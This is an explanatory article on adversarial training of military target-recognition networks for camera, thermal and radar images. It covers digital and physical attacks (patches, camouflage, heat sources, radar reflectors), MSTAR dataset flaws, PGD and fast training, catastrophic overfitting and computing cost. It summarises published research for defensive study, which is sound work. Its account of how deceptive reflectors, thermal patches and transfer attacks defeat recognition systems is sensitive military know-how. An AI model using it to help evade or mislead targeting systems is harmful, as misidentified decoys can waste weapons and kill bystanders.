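# Adversarial training of military target-recognition models: how well it works and what it costs

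## How target-recognition models work and how they are deceived

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and identifies their type, such as a tank, a truck or an anti-aircraft gun. Over the past ten years or so, deep neural networks, which learn from labelled images, have become the usual way to build it. Someone who alters an image in the right way, often too slightly for a person to notice, can make such a network give a wrong answer. To counter this, developers use adversarial training, in which they generate altered images while they train the network and teach it to classify them correctly. The military value of adversarial training depends on whether the resistance measured on test images also holds in the field, against painted vehicles, false heat patterns, radar reflectors and decoys.

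### What the sensors measure

A visible-light camera records the light that objects reflect. The image shows their colour, contrast and surface pattern, so painting an object changes how it appears, and the camera captures no image in darkness.

A thermal infrared camera records the radiation that objects give off because they are warm. The amount depends on a surface's temperature and its emissivity, meaning how readily it radiates at that temperature. A running engine or hot exhaust therefore stands out against cool ground day or night, and a new paint colour may make no difference. The same vehicle gives a different image after an hour's driving than after a night in the open.

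Synthetic aperture radar (SAR), carried on an aircraft or satellite, sends out microwave pulses and builds an image from the echoes it collects along its path. It works at night and through cloud. Each pixel records how strongly a patch of ground or metal scatters the pulse back. Corners and flat plates that face the radar return strong echoes, while the ground behind a vehicle, which the beam cannot reach, appears as a dark shadow. The vehicle itself appears as a cluster of bright points without colour or a full outline, which radar engineers describe with models of "attributed scattering centres". The pattern of points changes with the side from which the radar views the vehicle and with the depression angle, the steepness at which the beam slants down. SAR images can also mislead people without any interference by an enemy. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of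 Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) gives the example of a bridge, which can appear as several parallel bright lines because the echoes return by several routes.

### From an image to an answer

A neural network is a long series of calculations that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights. In training, a developer feeds in a labelled image and computes the loss, a number that grows with the network's error. Calculus then gives the gradient, which shows which way to change each weight to lower the loss. The developer changes each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process over thousands of images.

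Two kinds of network matter for ATR, classifiers and detectors. A classifier takes a small crop that contains one vehicle, scores each type on its list, and outputs the type with the highest score. It always outputs a type from the list, even if the vehicle is none of them, unless its developers add a reject class. A detector takes a whole scene and returns, for each object it proposes, a box with a position and size, a confidence that the box holds an object, and a type. It can therefore miss a vehicle or report one where there is only a bush, errors that have no counterpart in a classifier given ready-made crops.

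Whether it is harder to find a vehicle or to identify its type depends on the view. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), a detector had to learn 15 types of military vehicle from 24 photographs of each. In the close-up, ground-level test pictures, the vehicles mostly remained easy to see under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage. The difficulty was telling apart types that share a barrel, a turret, a hull and tracks. At several kilometres, where a vehicle covers few pixels, even finding it becomes difficult.

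### Altered images and altered objects

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, write the task as a search for a small change δ to an image x such that

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where f is the network and ε is the perturbation budget, the limit on how far the attack may change the input. Researchers most often measure the size of δ by the largest change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 then lets every pixel move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between black and white.

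To find δ, the attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to shift each pixel in the direction that increases the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes several small steps of this kind and brings the result back inside the budget after each one.

Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, tested a method closely related to PGD on footage of seven military and two civilian vehicles. They computed a single faint pattern, with a budget of 8/255, that was added to every frame to stop the detector from reporting anything. They fitted the pattern only to vehicles at 1,500 metres, then applied it at seven other ranges in daytime infrared. The detector's average score (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.55 to 0.07. Shuffling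 the pattern's pixels left the score at 0.46, and random noise of equal strength left it at 0.55, so the drop came from the arrangement of the changes rather than their size. The average makes the attack look slightly more effective than it was, because the detector scored only 0.10 at 4,500 metres even without the attack. The drop from 0.86 to 0.09 at 1,000 metres is better evidence.

All of this was done digitally, by changing pixels after the camera had formed the image. In war, an attacker would need access to the camera, its data stream or the software behind it. Van Lier and colleagues rate the chance of this as generally low, given the layers of security around military systems, but they think the consequences could be severe.

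A physical attack changes the object itself, so the attacker no longer controls the pixels directly. Wang and colleagues list printer colours, lighting, shadow, occlusion, rotation and bending of the surface as factors that can weaken its effect. Attackers compensate by computing the pattern over many simulated views at once, for instance with rotations of up to 15 degrees either way and at sizes from a quarter to one and a quarter of the original. They also keep to printable colours and avoid abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, which a camera would blur. The pattern may be an adversarial patch, which covers part of the object and works from a limited range of views, or adversarial camouflage, which wraps the whole vehicle.

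A paper can easily blur the difference between digital and physical attacks. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) uses software to restyle the vehicle in a photograph so that it matches its surroundings and lowers the detector's confidence. Someone would still have to paint the result on a real vehicle. The stripes that Russian crews have painted on some trucks are a physical change, whatever their purpose. An attacker has to warm, cool or insulate the surface to deceive an infrared camera, and change the vehicle's shape or add reflectors to deceive radar.

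The budget ε describes none of this well. New paint can change the pixels on a vehicle by far more than 8/255 and leaves the sky untouched, while the usual digital attack may change every pixel in the picture slightly.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attack is easiest for someone who has the model's design and weights and can compute gradients directly. Researchers call this a white-box attack. Van Lier and colleagues name several ways to get such access: an insider in a partner organisation, theft over a network, interception while several parties train a model jointly, and reverse engineering of hardware. If a developer starts from a public model, some of this information is already available to attackers.

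An attacker without access to the model can build or download a substitute and compute an attack on that, but the attack often transfers poorly to the real model. Van Lier and colleagues fitted a pattern to a daytime infrared detector that cut its scores by up to 97%, but the same pattern cut scores by only 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. A pattern made for visible light cut infrared scores by 7% in daytime and 2% at night. All the detectors used the YOLOv3 design but were trained on different images. The test images also changed with the detector, so the results don't show how much of the loss came from each.

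An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs a new attack against it, which is a harder test than reusing existing attacks. For example, defensive distillation, which trains one network on the softened outputs of another, looked strong until Carlini and Wagner built an attack that broke it. Stopping an existing patch therefore doesn't show that a defence will stop a new one designed to defeat it.

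Attackers may also want to hide a target so that a detector reports empty ground, have it misclassified so that a tank is labelled a lorry, or make something harmless look like a target, which wastes ammunition and can kill bystanders. An inflatable tank can do the last of these even if the attacker knows nothing about the model. Hiding is harder over time, because a vehicle has to stay hidden in frame after frame, while a decoy has succeeded once it draws one missile.

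### How researchers keep score

The counts in this table are invented. They describe a classifier tested on 200 images and a detector tested on a scene with four vehicles.

| Measure | Invented counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 180 of 200 unaltered images named correctly | 90% |
| Robust accuracy | 80 of the same 200 still named correctly under a stated attack | 40% |
| Attack success rate | 100 of the 180 correct answers turned into errors | 56% |
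| Average precision (AP) | Five boxes, from most to least confident: right, right, wrong, right, wrong; one vehicle missed | (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.69 |

Robust accuracy is meaningful only with the attack and its budget stated, because a weaker attack yields a higher number. The attack success rate depends on the attacker's goal and on which images count as attempts. If the attacker in the table wanted tanks to be classified as lorries, and 30 of the 100 errors the attack caused were of this kind, the rate would be 17%. If any error counted as a success and all 200 images counted as attempts, including the 20 that the classifier got wrong without an attack, the rate would be 60%. Papers make these choices differently, so their rates are not directly comparable.

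Average precision (AP) is higher when a detector ranks real vehicles above false alarms. The detector's boxes are listed from most to least confident, and for each correct box, one calculates the share of boxes up to that point that are correct. AP is the sum of these shares divided by the number of real vehicles, so a missed vehicle adds zero. For example, if a detector finds three of four vehicles and the third of its four boxes is a false alarm, the shares are 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and AP is 2.75/4, or about 0.69. A box usually counts as correct if the area it shares with the true outline is at least half of the total area the two cover. Mean average precision (mAP), the score in van Lier's experiment, is the average of AP over the types of vehicle.

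None of these measures weights errors by their consequences, so mistaking a T-72 tank for a T-62 counts the same as mistaking it for a lorry.

### The MSTAR dataset and its limits

More than half of studies on radar target recognition still use the Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition (MSTAR) dataset, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a larger dataset to replace it. An airborne radar of Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR images in the 1990s, at a resolution of about 0.3 metres. The public part covers ten vehicles: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70 armoured vehicles, the 2S1 howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. In the standard setup, a network trains on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 17 degrees and is tested on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees,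 with a few hundred images of each vehicle in each set. Networks passed 99% accuracy on this test in 2016.

A score of 99% may come partly from the background rather than the vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image in both training and testing, leaving only a thin frame of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Radar researchers had reported this reliance on the background as early as 2004.

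Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a result fairly among its contributors, to split each network's score between vehicle, shadow and surrounding ground. Across eight networks, the ground accounted for between 27% and 50% of the score, and the network with the largest ground share also had the highest test accuracy. Networks rely on the ground partly because the contrast between vehicle and ground in MSTAR differs from one vehicle type to another but stays the same from the training images to the test images, so they can use it to identify the type. When Li and colleagues evened out the contrast, the ground's share shrank, but the larger networks could still use the ground's texture.

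The background stops helping when the surroundings change. ATRNet-STAR covers 40 civilian vehicle types in five scenes, and Shaya trained a network on the two simple scenes and tested it on the three cluttered ones. Accuracy fell from 96.8% to 22.8%. Blanking out everything except the vehicle raised it to 30.8%, so the background had been doing harm, but removing it recovered only a small part of the loss. Shaya's study is a single-author preprint, and its results for civilian vehicles may not carry over to tanks, but the baselines published with the dataset for the same split were also low, between 12.9% and 33.6%.

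Viewing angle also affects accuracy, but MSTAR's standard test varies the depression angle by only two degrees. On ATRNet-STAR, with the amount of training data held constant, Shaya found that average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. In another test, some vehicle types had no training images at the test angle. When the nearest training images of those types were 45 degrees away, the network misidentified 89.5% of their test images as vehicles it had seen at the test angle.

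Keydel, Lee and Moore described the MSTAR programme's plan to test under "extended operating conditions" that would reflect real battlefields. They pointed out that methods built on measured examples work only for the situations in their reference data. This limit applies to networks trained on MSTAR, whose reference data are centred vehicles on grass.

In the 2025 robustness study that describes the bridges, attacks with budgets as small as 1/255, or one brightness level per pixel, fooled five networks that had near-perfect clean accuracy on MSTAR. Adversarial training can make such networks more robust, but because of the dataset's defect, even a network with high robust accuracy on MSTAR may still identify some targets from the grass in the background.

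## How adversarial training works

Adversarial training adds an attack to each step of ordinary training. Before each weight update, a program searches for the change to the image that raises the network's loss the most. The network then trains on the altered image with the correct label. For example, if the network classifies an altered image of a T-72 as a T-62, it trains on that image with the label "T-72".

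### The objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the procedure as one formula, which researchers on radar target recognition now use too:

min_θ E_(x,y) ( max_(δ∈S) L(θ, x + δ, y) )

Here x is an image, y is its correct label and θ stands for the network's weights. L is the loss, δ is a change to the image, and S is the permitted attack set, meaning all the changes the attacker may make. E is the average over the kind of images the network has to classify. The part in parentheses is the inner step, which finds the change in S with the highest loss on one image. The outer step adjusts the weights to make this worst-case loss as low as possible on average.

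The formula does not specify S. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) write in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the right choice depends on the field of application. Most researchers let S contain every change of at most ε per pixel, partly because such changes are hard for people to see. One can also think of S as the differences that a good model should ignore. S can then be too large as well as too small, because a very large set would include the differences that distinguish a T-62 from a T-72.

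### A worked example

For a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, the inner step needs no search. In an invented example, a classifier has three inputs with the weights (3, −1, 2), and a positive score means "tank" and a negative one "lorry". A tank with the inputs (0.2, 0.5, 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.5, so its margin is 0.5.

If an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1, the worst change lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight, giving (0.1, 0.6, 0.1). The score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 0.6 to −0.1, so the classifier labels the tank a lorry. The largest possible drop always equals the limit on each change times the sum of the weights' absolute values. This classifier can therefore withstand changes of at most 0.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.083, per input.

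Doubling all the weights doubles the margin to 1.0 and the damage to 1.2, so the attack still succeeds. The classifier needs more margin for the same total weight. The second weight is the obvious one to change because it lowers this tank's score and gives the attacker something to exploit. Halving it to −0.5 raises the margin to 0.75 and cuts the damage to 0.55, which restores the correct label.

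Training on the altered image moves the weights in this direction. For an image labelled "tank", the update adds a multiple of the inputs to the weights. If the multiple is one half, the altered inputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) change the weights to (3.05, −0.7, 2.05). The original image now has a margin of 0.67, and an attack can reduce it by at most 0.58, so the tank keeps its label by 0.09. The update also reduces the margin of some other images. For a lorry with the inputs (0.1, 0.6, 0.05), the margin falls from 0.2 to about 0.01.

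Images are easier to attack because they have so many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that the damage grows with the number of inputs even when the change to each stays the same. An MSTAR image has 16,384 pixels. If a linear classifier's weights averaged only 0.01 in size, changing each pixel by one brightness level could shift its score by 0.64. When Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, changing each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness scale, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

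### From one step to many

A deep network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it behaves almost linearly close to any one image. They therefore computed the gradient once and moved every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Earlier researchers had trained on adversarial examples, but they had to run a slow optimisation to make each one. The fast gradient sign method makes each example in one step, which made the training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave the ordinary image and the altered image equal weight in the loss (a later variant, TRADES, makes the balance between accuracy and robustness adjustable). They generated new altered images throughout training so that the attack matched the network's current weights. On handwritten digits, the network's error rate under the one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%,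 but its average confidence in its wrong answers was still 81.4%.

These results came from a test with the same one-step attack that had supplied the training images. Mądry and colleagues found that with large budgets, networks trained on one-step examples fitted the narrow range of images that the method produces and had no resistance to an attack with several steps. They also cited an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. No classifier can be that robust, because an attacker who may change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The one-step attack had failed to find such images.

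Their remedy was to train against projected gradient descent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, they let the attack change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness levels, in seven steps of 2 levels each.

1. **Random start.** The program adds a random amount between −8 and +8 to each pixel. A pixel with a brightness of 100 might start at 103.
2. **Gradient.** With the weights fixed, the program works out for each pixel whether a higher or a lower value would raise the loss.
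3. **Signed step.** It moves each pixel 2 levels in that direction, however large or small the gradient is. The pixel goes from 103 to 105.
4. **Projection.** It returns any pixel that has left the permitted range to the edge of that range, which for this pixel runs from 92 to 108. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the program has taken seven steps. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the pixel goes to 107, then to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and stays there.
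5. **Weight update.** The program computes the loss on the finished image with its original label and adjusts the weights to lower it.

Steps 2 to 4 fit into one line, in which α is the step size and Π is the projection:

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_t, y)) )

The program then repeats this process for the next batch of images. Each step of the search requires another pass through the network. Because of the random start, the search begins at a different point each time training returns to the same image. Some researchers omit the random start. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for example, trains radar target-recognition networks with the same objective and a budget of 8/255, but starts the search from the unaltered image.

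The weight update treats the altered image as fixed, although a change in the weights also changes which alteration is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, justifies this shortcut if the loss is smooth and the search has found the true maximum. Neither condition strictly holds for these networks. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

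The evidence that PGD comes close to the true maximum is also empirical. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They concluded that other gradient-based attacks were unlikely to do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss could exist. Measured accuracy still depends on the number of PGD steps. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 50.0% accuracy against seven steps and 45.8% against twenty.

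Network size also affects whether adversarial training works. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small networks against PGD, some ended up giving the same answer for every image, although ordinary training produced accurate classifiers of the same size. This could be a problem for recognition software that has to be small enough to run on a drone or a missile.

### What the trained network can resist

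If the loss is low for every change in S, no attack in S can succeed. Training aims for this guarantee but falls short, because PGD only estimates the worst case and the loss never reaches zero. Even a perfect result would cover only the attack set and budget used in training, on images like those in the training data. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3, and its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that value. For a network trained on MSTAR at 8/255, the protection covers faint changes to images of centred vehicles on grass. *ARMOR* defines robustness as accuracy against PGD at a stated budget, so its scores don't measure resistance to anything else.

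Adding random noise to the training images gives less protection than adversarial training because random noise rarely hits the worst case. In the linear example, if each input moves up or down by 0.1 at random, only one of the eight possible combinations flips the label. With the 16,384 pixels of an MSTAR image and weights of equal size, the worst change moves the score 128 times as far as a typical random one. Goodfellow and colleagues trained handwritten-digit networks with two kinds of noise at the same budget. Their error rates under the one-step attack were 86.2% and 90.4%, about the same as without any defence.

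Another method that needs little computation is to generate adversarial images once and mix them into the training data, but the images then stay the same while the weights change. In an extreme case from the linear example, the weights (−1, 1, −1) would classify the stored image (0.1, 0.6, 0.1) correctly, with a score of 0.4, but an attacker who knew the new weights would use (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), which scores −0.2. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes a compromise that alternates between generating altered images from the network in training and from other networks trained beforehand. This made the network considerably more robust to attacks transferred from models not used in training, which is a realistic threat if the enemy has no access to the weights. It also left the network more vulnerable to one-step attacks by someone with full access, and Mądry and colleagues objected that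 PGD still reliably fools such networks.

Randomized smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee, which PGD training does not, that no change to an image below a certain size will alter the model's answer. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) classify many copies of an image, each with different random noise, and take the most common answer. They use how clearly that answer wins to calculate a distance within which no change to the image would alter it. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, they certified 49% accuracy against changes smaller than 0.5. They measure a change by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values in the image, so altering a single colour value by half the brightness scale reaches that limit. A change of 8/255 to every value in a 224 by 224 colour image measures about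 12, so the guarantee covers much smaller changes than PGD training aims to resist.

### When the attacker places an object

An attacker who repaints a vehicle or sticks a patch on it makes changes outside the usual set S of allowed perturbations. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested PGD-trained networks against physical attacks of this kind. One of their face-recognition networks kept 74% accuracy against pixel changes of 8 levels, while an ordinary network's accuracy fell to zero. Against patterned spectacle frames covering only 6.5% of the image, even the best PGD-trained network fell below 40% once the attack was strong enough. Accuracy with randomized smoothing stayed below 20%.

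Wu and colleagues then changed only the inner step. The program slides a grey rectangle across the image, finds the position where the rectangle raises the loss most, and runs PGD inside it with a budget of half the brightness scale or more. Trying every position is slow, so a faster version tests only a few places where the gradient is large. On 40 images of stop signs with adversarial stickers, networks trained this way kept more than 90% accuracy with the full search and about 85% with the faster one. The best PGD-trained network stayed below 50% against the stronger attacks. Some of the new training's protection also carried over to the spectacle frames, which aren't rectangular.

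All these attacks were digital. Wu and colleagues regard their figures as a lower bound on robustness to real stickers, since a real sticker must also survive printing and changes of viewpoint. That reasoning is sound for small stickers but doesn't cover paint over a whole vehicle, which is a different attack. Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020), in *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, also let the patch move during the search. They report much better robustness on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, with no loss of clean accuracy.

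For a thermal camera, the permitted set has to reflect how a heat source looks in the image. *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs* (2021) starts from a photograph of a single bulb, a round spot that is brightest at the centre and fades outwards. The brightness and width of the spot are fixed at their measured values, so the attacker chooses only where each bulb goes. This cuts the number of values to optimise by a factor of nearly 1,000 compared with a free pattern of pixels. In *HOTCOLD Block*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put warming and cooling pastes on a person's body and optimise the size, shape and position of the patches. Both are attacks, but a defender could use the same descriptions in the inner step, which would then move bulbs or patches instead of adjusting pixels.

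Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, did this for radar and trained a network on the resulting images. They describe each added reflector by seven numbers, including its strength, its position in two directions, its length and its orientation. A radar model turns these numbers into the bright spot that the reflector would leave in the image. The inner step starts with reflectors of random types at random places on the vehicle or its shadow. It then changes the numbers in the direction that raises the loss, keeps each within a set range, and accepts some steps that don't help so that the search doesn't get stuck. With three reflectors, the search adjusts 21 numbers, while PGD on the same image adjusts 7,744 pixels.

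They tested this on MSTAR with AConvNet, a small network designed for radar images. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly after each kind of training.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on PGD changes | Trained on simulated reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 96.5 | 97.4 |
| One reflector | 39.6 | 39.3 | 80.8 |
| Three reflectors | 8.1 | 10.9 | 46.3 |
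| PGD, budget 4/255 | 41.9 | 86.5 | 13.4 |

PGD training gave almost no protection against reflectors. Training on reflectors helped a good deal against them, but it left the network weaker against PGD than it would have been with no adversarial training. The total amount of change doesn't explain the difference, because three reflectors change pixels by an average of about 1.4 levels across the whole image, well under the PGD budget of 4. However, nearly all of that change falls on about 96 pixels. The comparison covers one network on one dataset.

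The limits on the reflectors matter as much as their form. In their main experiments, Peng and colleagues capped a reflector's apparent brightness at that of the target's brightest point. With this cap, a single reflector could cause errors on 45.6% of images, averaged over eight networks. Raising the cap by 0.5 decibels increased the share to 69.0%, and raising it by 1.5 decibels increased it to 79.3%. A defender who sets the limit slightly too low in training therefore leaves out many attacks that an enemy could carry out with a somewhat larger reflector.

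Their attacker is stronger than a real one in another respect, because the program chooses new reflectors for each image. A real crew has to fix its reflectors in place before it knows which side the radar will view. *SAIPAS* (2025) accounts for this by searching for reflector positions and orientations that work over a continuous range of viewing angles. Its attack caused errors in 69.1% of cases with four reflectors and full access to AConvNet. Training against such an attacker would require the inner step to find one arrangement that raises the average loss over many views of the same vehicle, using images or simulations from all those angles.

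## The computing cost

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each step of the attack needs a forward pass, which computes the network's output and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradient.

### Counting the passes

Ordinary training runs one forward and one backward pass per batch. Training against a K-step attack needs K such pairs to alter the images and one more to update the weights, so *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi et al., 2019) puts the computation at roughly K + 1 times that of ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, a model that normally trains in one day needs about eleven days.

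Eleven days is somewhat too high, because some passes require less computation than others. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the arithmetic in units of one forward pass. A backward pass that computes gradients for all the weights takes about two units, so an ordinary training step takes three. Each attack step takes about two, one for the forward pass and one for the image gradient. Ten attack steps and the weight update therefore take 23 units, or just under eight days for a model that normally trains in one day. Bartoldson and colleagues trained with TRADES, which also compares the network's outputs on the original and altered images. This raises the total to 27 units, or nine days.

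On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues recorded 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 minutes, or almost four days, for adversarial training with seven-step PGD. Adversarial training took 6.9 times as long, which is between the 8 times predicted by the simple rule and the 5.7 times predicted by the finer count.

### Reusing gradients

The backward pass used to update the weights already runs through the whole network, so extending it to the image takes almost no extra computation. Shafahi and colleagues used this to update the weights and the image in the same pass. Because each pass changes the image by only one step, they trained on each batch eight times in a row, altering the images further each time. To keep the total work constant, they went through the dataset an eighth as often.

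"Free" adversarial training, the method of Shafahi and colleagues, took 785 minutes, five more than ordinary training. The resulting network had 86.0% clean accuracy and 46.3% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 87.3% and 45.5% for a network trained against seven-step PGD. Ordinary training gave 95.0% clean accuracy and 0% under attack. Other groups had used 53 and 128 graphics processors for adversarial training on ImageNet, while Shafahi and colleagues needed four processors and two days.

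### Training on a single step

Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, went back to the one-step attack, which Mądry and colleagues had found too weak to train on. They started it from a random point, as PGD does, then took one step of 10 brightness levels and cut the result back to the budget of 8. This needs two forward and two backward passes per batch, about twice the computation of ordinary training. They also used half-precision arithmetic and a training schedule that reaches good accuracy in fewer epochs (runs through the training images). The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with these general speed-ups, on one graphics processor. Robust accuracy is measured against 50-step PGD with ten random starts.

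| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-step PGD | 82.5 | 50.7 | 69 |
| Reused gradients, eight repeats | 78.4 | 46.2 | 21 |
| One step of 10 levels, random start | 83.8 | 46.1 | 12 |
| One step of 16 levels, random start | 86.1 | 0.0 | 12 |
| One step of 8 levels, no random start | 85.2 | 0.0 | 12 |

One-step training is 4.6 points less robust than PGD training in Wong and colleagues' own table, although they describe it as just as effective. It takes less than a fifth of the time. Most of the saving over earlier work came from a smaller network, the shorter schedule and half-precision arithmetic. Mądry's original seven-step training took 4,966 minutes on Wong's hardware. With these changes, seven-step training reached 45% robust accuracy in 17 minutes, and the switch to one step cut this to 6.

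### Catastrophic overfitting

The last two rows of the table show a failure that Wong and colleagues named catastrophic overfitting. At some point in one-step training, accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly falls to almost zero, while the network still resists the one-step attack. The two failed networks have the highest clean accuracy in the table, so the failure cannot be detected from that measure.

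*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) recorded the collapse on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. In a second run, which saved the network every 100 batches, it fell from 44% to 11% between two saves, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Until the collapse, the one-step attack had changed images in largely the same direction as PGD, but afterwards the two directions were unrelated. The one-step attack used in training had stopped finding harmful changes, so the network was in effect training on ordinary images.

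Researchers explain the collapse in several ways. Wong and colleagues point out that one full step from the unaltered image moves nearly every pixel by exactly the budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Consistent with this, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) found in *SORA* that a collapsed network resisted one-step changes of 6 levels but did much worse at 2 levels. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) also attributes the collapse to the narrow range of directions that a single step explores. Pan found that moving the weights gradually from a robust state to the collapsed one changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed about 70% of the robustness, so the loss does little to push the weights back.

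Some warning signs of the collapse take little computation to detect. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that a few altered images with a lower loss than the originals appear before the collapse, and that a penalty on them prevents it. Teymourian and colleagues compare the gradient from the attack step with the gradient from the weight update, both of which training computes anyway. In one run, the two gradients began to diverge about 50 batches before the accuracy figures did. To prevent the collapse, they vary the size of the attack step. Pan keeps a running average of the weights and returns to it when robustness on held-out images drops. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this safeguard, and none did with it. However, the method needs a modified loss and fails with plain one-step training.

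A weak test can miss the collapse. On Pan's collapsed network, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, while ten-step PGD defeated the network. Strong tests need more computation, and the one Wong and colleagues used takes 500 pairs of forward and backward passes per image. However, they could detect a collapse during training by running PGD on one small batch.

### What more computing buys

Two studies tested how much robustness improves with more computing. Both used CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

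Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks, which took more than 10,000 hours of graphics-processor time. They varied the size of the network, the loss, the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10) and the length of training, and trained some of the networks on a million synthetic images as well. They sorted the runs into 19 groups by computing used, took the best result in each group and fitted a curve:

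accuracy = C × (computing)^0.01

With an exponent this small, ten times the computing raises a robust accuracy of 60% to about 61.4%, while the electricity bill grows about ninefold. Debenedetti and colleagues conclude that extra computing helps much less in adversarial training than in standard training, but they relied on earlier studies for standard training and did not run a matched comparison. When they repeated a published recipe with a reported robust accuracy of 63.6%, they got 59.9%. Closing that gap would take far more than ten times the computing on their own curve. They did not repeat runs to measure how much results vary by chance, since one large network took more than 16 days on four processors.

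The exponent may also be low because the amount of data was nearly fixed. Bartoldson and colleagues increased the data along with the networks. They made 238 training runs with networks of 6 to 316 million weights and 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and used ten-step PGD throughout. To the results they fitted

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where L is the loss, N the number of weights, D the number of training images, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E stays. With good synthetic images, the most efficient plan was to enlarge N and D at about the same rate. A network they trained on this basis with 500 million images reached 73.7% robust and 93.7% clean accuracy, which was the record in 2024, about three points above the previous one. It took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

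The fitted curve levels off near 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human-level performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024, even with unlimited perfect data. That is up to a billion times the computing used in their largest run, so the estimate extrapolates far beyond their experiments. Still, it supports their view that better methods matter more than additional computing.

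Part of the remaining error comes from the test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 altered images that had fooled the best network and judged that 727 no longer clearly showed the labelled object, with some showing a different one. If people got every other image right, their average would be 90.5%, close to the projected ceiling. Without the 727 images, the network's score rises from 73.7% to 79.5%. The judges were few and not independent, and the study did not cover radar or infrared images, where alterations of up to 8/255 may hide more or less of the target.

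### Radar images, detectors and rendered attacks

Adversarial training on MSTAR takes little computing. Wickramasinghe and colleagues used ten-step PGD on 2,747 radar images, fewer than the 3,671 in the setup described earlier. They give no training times, but their figures allow an estimate. The most demanding of their three networks needs about 1.2 billion operations per forward pass. At 23 units per image, 100 epochs take about 7 × 10¹⁵ operations. The graphics card they used for testing would finish in about 15 minutes at a tenth of its peak speed. The record CIFAR-10 network took over 100,000 times as much computing. Developers training on MSTAR therefore have no good reason to risk one-step training.

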